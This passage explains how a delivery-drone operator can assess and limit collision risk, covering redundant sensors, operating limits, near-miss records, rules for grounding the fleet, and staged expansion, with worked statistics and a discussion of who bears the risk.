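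| Wind limit | Gusts, kites and blown debris | Hazards in calm weather |
| Ground scan | Cranes and other obstacles that stay in place | Anything that arrives after the scan |
| Construction notice | Planned cranes | Unreported cranes, animals and debris |
| Parachute | Harm to people below after many kinds of failure | The collision itself, and falls from low height |
| Route over fewer people | Harm to people below | People at the delivery point |

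A second sensor helps only if it detects what the first one misses:

share missed by both = share missed by the camera × share of those that the radar also misses

If the camera misses one obstacle in 100, the radar must detect at least 90% of the obstacles the camera misses to meet the invented operator's limit. A good record on ordinary obstacles doesn't show that it can. To show this, the tester would need 29 camera misses, all detected by the radar, and collecting them would take about 2,900 ordinary encounters, nearly as many as testing the whole system directly. Staging cases that the camera is likely to miss is faster, but the result depends on which cases the tester chose.

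Sensors that work in different ways can still fail together, because they may share a power supply, computer or tracker. Training can also make them miss the same obstacles. If a developer uses lidar to label the camera's training pictures, any wire that the lidar misses has no label, and the camera model learns to treat it as background.

The operator must also decide what the drone should do when its sensors disagree. Suppose the camera misses 1% of obstacles and gives 0.3 false alarms an hour, while the radar misses 5% and gives 0.2 false alarms an hour. If the drone dodges when either sensor reports an obstacle, it may have up to 0.5 false alarms an hour. If it dodges only when both do, it may miss up to 6% of obstacles.

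Simple rules are easier to check than a learned model. Bishop and colleagues give the example of braking when lidar shows that the vehicle is approaching a fixed obstacle too quickly. A drone that brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but 15 metres from 10 m/s. The rule depends on accurate lidar readings, however. Lidar can miss thin wires, and at Pendleton faulty lidar readings led two drones to cut their own power.

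Operating limits keep a drone away from hazards without requiring it to detect them. If one encounter in 100 happens in a gust that the drone can't handle, a wind limit that prevents nine-tenths of these would still leave one collision per 1,000 encounters, which is the operator's whole allowance. The limit should cover gusts as well as average wind, and the operator should measure both near the route because buildings change the wind.

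Flying 100 feet higher would have cleared the crane at Tolleson, but it would have made no difference at Waco or Huntington Woods, where drones hit cables while climbing away from a delivery. To avoid such collisions, the operator has to choose delivery points with clear space overhead. A higher route can also bring the drone closer to crewed aircraft.

After Tolleson, Amazon stopped deliveries in the area for two days, according to Niles. Surveys are worthless against birds and plastic sheets, as one of his readers said of all moving targets, but they can catch cranes, which often stay up for hours. A crane that goes up at a random time between scans remains unnoticed for half the interval on average. That is two and a half hours with scans five hours apart, and half an hour with hourly scans. If the builder sends a construction notice, the operator can learn about the crane before it arrives.

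Parachutes reduce the harm from a crash but don't prevent it. Ignoring air resistance, an 80-pound (36-kilogram) drone that falls from 60 metres hits the ground with about 21,000 joules of energy. If it descends under a parachute at 5 metres per second, it hits with about 450 joules, but a wind of 10 metres per second would carry it 120 metres sideways, perhaps onto a road. A fall from 10 metres takes only 1.4 seconds, which may be too short for a parachute to open.

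Moving a route is often simpler. If a canal has a tenth as many people beside it as a busy street, flying along the canal instead cuts expected injuries from falling drones to about a tenth, even if the detector doesn't improve.

### Turning service experience into evidence

Collisions are too rare to show whether these safeguards are working, so the operator also needs records of near misses. It should record at least:

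- an obstacle that the drone detected later than it should have, even if it avoided a collision
- an object that passed within a set distance, such as five metres, without being detected
- a swerve that brought the drone close to something else
- an unexplained loss of data, or damage found after landing.

Missed detections can reveal a near miss that nobody noticed. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped one. The moving car's tracker loses the stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash, so a run of 12 is two frames short of a crash.

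Each record needs enough detail for someone to judge it later. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) recommend keeping the software version, the conditions and the sensor data that led to each decision. They point out that a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They also show that logs that record failures without distinguishing misses from false alarms can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to be cautious.

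Unnoticed misses bias the count. Suppose the fleet passes within five metres of 500 objects in a year, and the detector misses ten of them. A log containing only the objects that the detector reported would show 490 passes and no misses. The upper confidence bound on the miss rate would be about 0.6%, although the true rate is 2%. More flying would make this worse, because the bound would keep falling.

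Someone reviewing a random 5% of the flights would have about a 60% chance of finding none of the ten misses. An independent list of obstacles is more useful. If construction notices show where cranes stood last month, the operator can check whether its logs include every crane that a drone passed. No such list exists for birds, and some misses don't lead to collisions because the bird moves out of the way.

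### When to stop flying

A detector that just meets the operator's target has about a 1% chance of a collision in its first 10,000 hours, compared with 63% for one that causes a collision every 10,000 hours on average. One early collision is therefore strong evidence of a problem, and Bishop and colleagues consider a total loss of confidence a reasonable response. The operator should ground every drone running that release until it understands the cause.

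It should also stop launches on a route whenever a drone's data end unexpectedly. At Tolleson, this rule would probably have kept the second drone on the ground.

The operator can decide in advance how many near misses will stop the fleet. Suppose it normally expects two in 10,000 hours and will stop at the sixth. If the near-miss rate has not changed, chance alone would stop the fleet in about 1.7% of such periods. If the rate had tripled, the rule would stop the fleet in about 55% of them. A lower threshold would detect the change more often but also cause more needless stops.

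### Expanding in stages

Suppose the operator starts with a fifth of its planned flying and completes 10,000 hours in a year without a collision. The upper bound on the collision rate is then about 3 per 10,000 hours, or 300 times the target. The result is weak because the drones would have met only about ten unmapped obstacles.

The next stage must therefore be tolerable even if collisions happen at that rate, which would mean 15 collisions in a year of 50,000 flight hours. Whether that is tolerable depends mainly on what the drones fly over. The table assumes a limit of one injury per million flight hours and uses invented chances of injury.

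| Area | Chance that a collision injures someone | Injuries per million hours at the upper bound | Collision-free hours needed to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 3,000 |
| Quiet suburb, with parachutes | 1 in 200 | 1.5 | 15,000 |
| Town centre | 1 in 20 | 15 | 150,000 |

After 10,000 hours, the operator could expand over farmland but not yet over the suburb. Even 150,000 hours over farmland would not justify flying over the town, because the drones might meet few obstacles there and none of the town's cables. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor is initially 80% confident in a system and has reason to expect fewer difficult situations in the new area. After 200 failure-free scenarios there, the assessor's confidence is about 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it only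 to about 90%. The operator should therefore start in each new area with a few drones and count obstacle encounters as well as hours.

Bishop and colleagues approach expansion differently, by calculating how much longer a system is likely to operate without an accident. The answer depends on how confident the operator was, before service began, that the system had no fault that could cause one. After 10,000 collision-free hours, their method gives:

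| Initial confidence that the system has no such fault | Further hours with a 95% chance of no collision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 82% | 10,000 |
| 92% | 50,000 |

An operator would find it hard to justify 92% for a learned detector. A growing fleet also uses up the further hours sooner. With the figures in the last row, a fleet of constant size could fly for another five times as long as it already has, but one that had grown steadily from nothing and kept growing at the same rate could fly for only about another 1.45 times as long as it already has.

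Both calculations assume that the drones and their conditions stay the same. Summer flights are weak evidence about winter flights. If the full fleet got a new release every month, each release would fly only about 4,170 hours, so none would reach 10,000 hours.

### Who bears the risk

Traditional safety engineering assumes that the first unit sold is already safe enough, which may be impossible to show for a system that relies on machine learning. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner propose allowing deployment if the expected level of safety is acceptable, even though the true risk may be higher, as long as experience in service quickly reduces the uncertainty. Drones have a similar problem, because obstacles that nobody thought to include in the tests will appear only in real flights.

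The objection is that the operator gets the revenue and the data, while much of the risk falls on people under the routes, most of whom never agreed to take part. Strigini (2023) observes that people may accept a low probability of accidents but feel uneasy when that probability is uncertain. Their unease is reasonable, since a 10% doubt about the estimated collision rate can multiply the expected rate by 100.

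A single operator would also struggle to meet Koopman and Wagner's condition, because its drones would rarely encounter the hazards its tests left out. The case for flying is much stronger if operators share their near-miss records and expand only where the upper bound of the risk is tolerable. Someone other than the operator should decide when flights resume after a collision, because the operator loses money every day its drones are on the ground.
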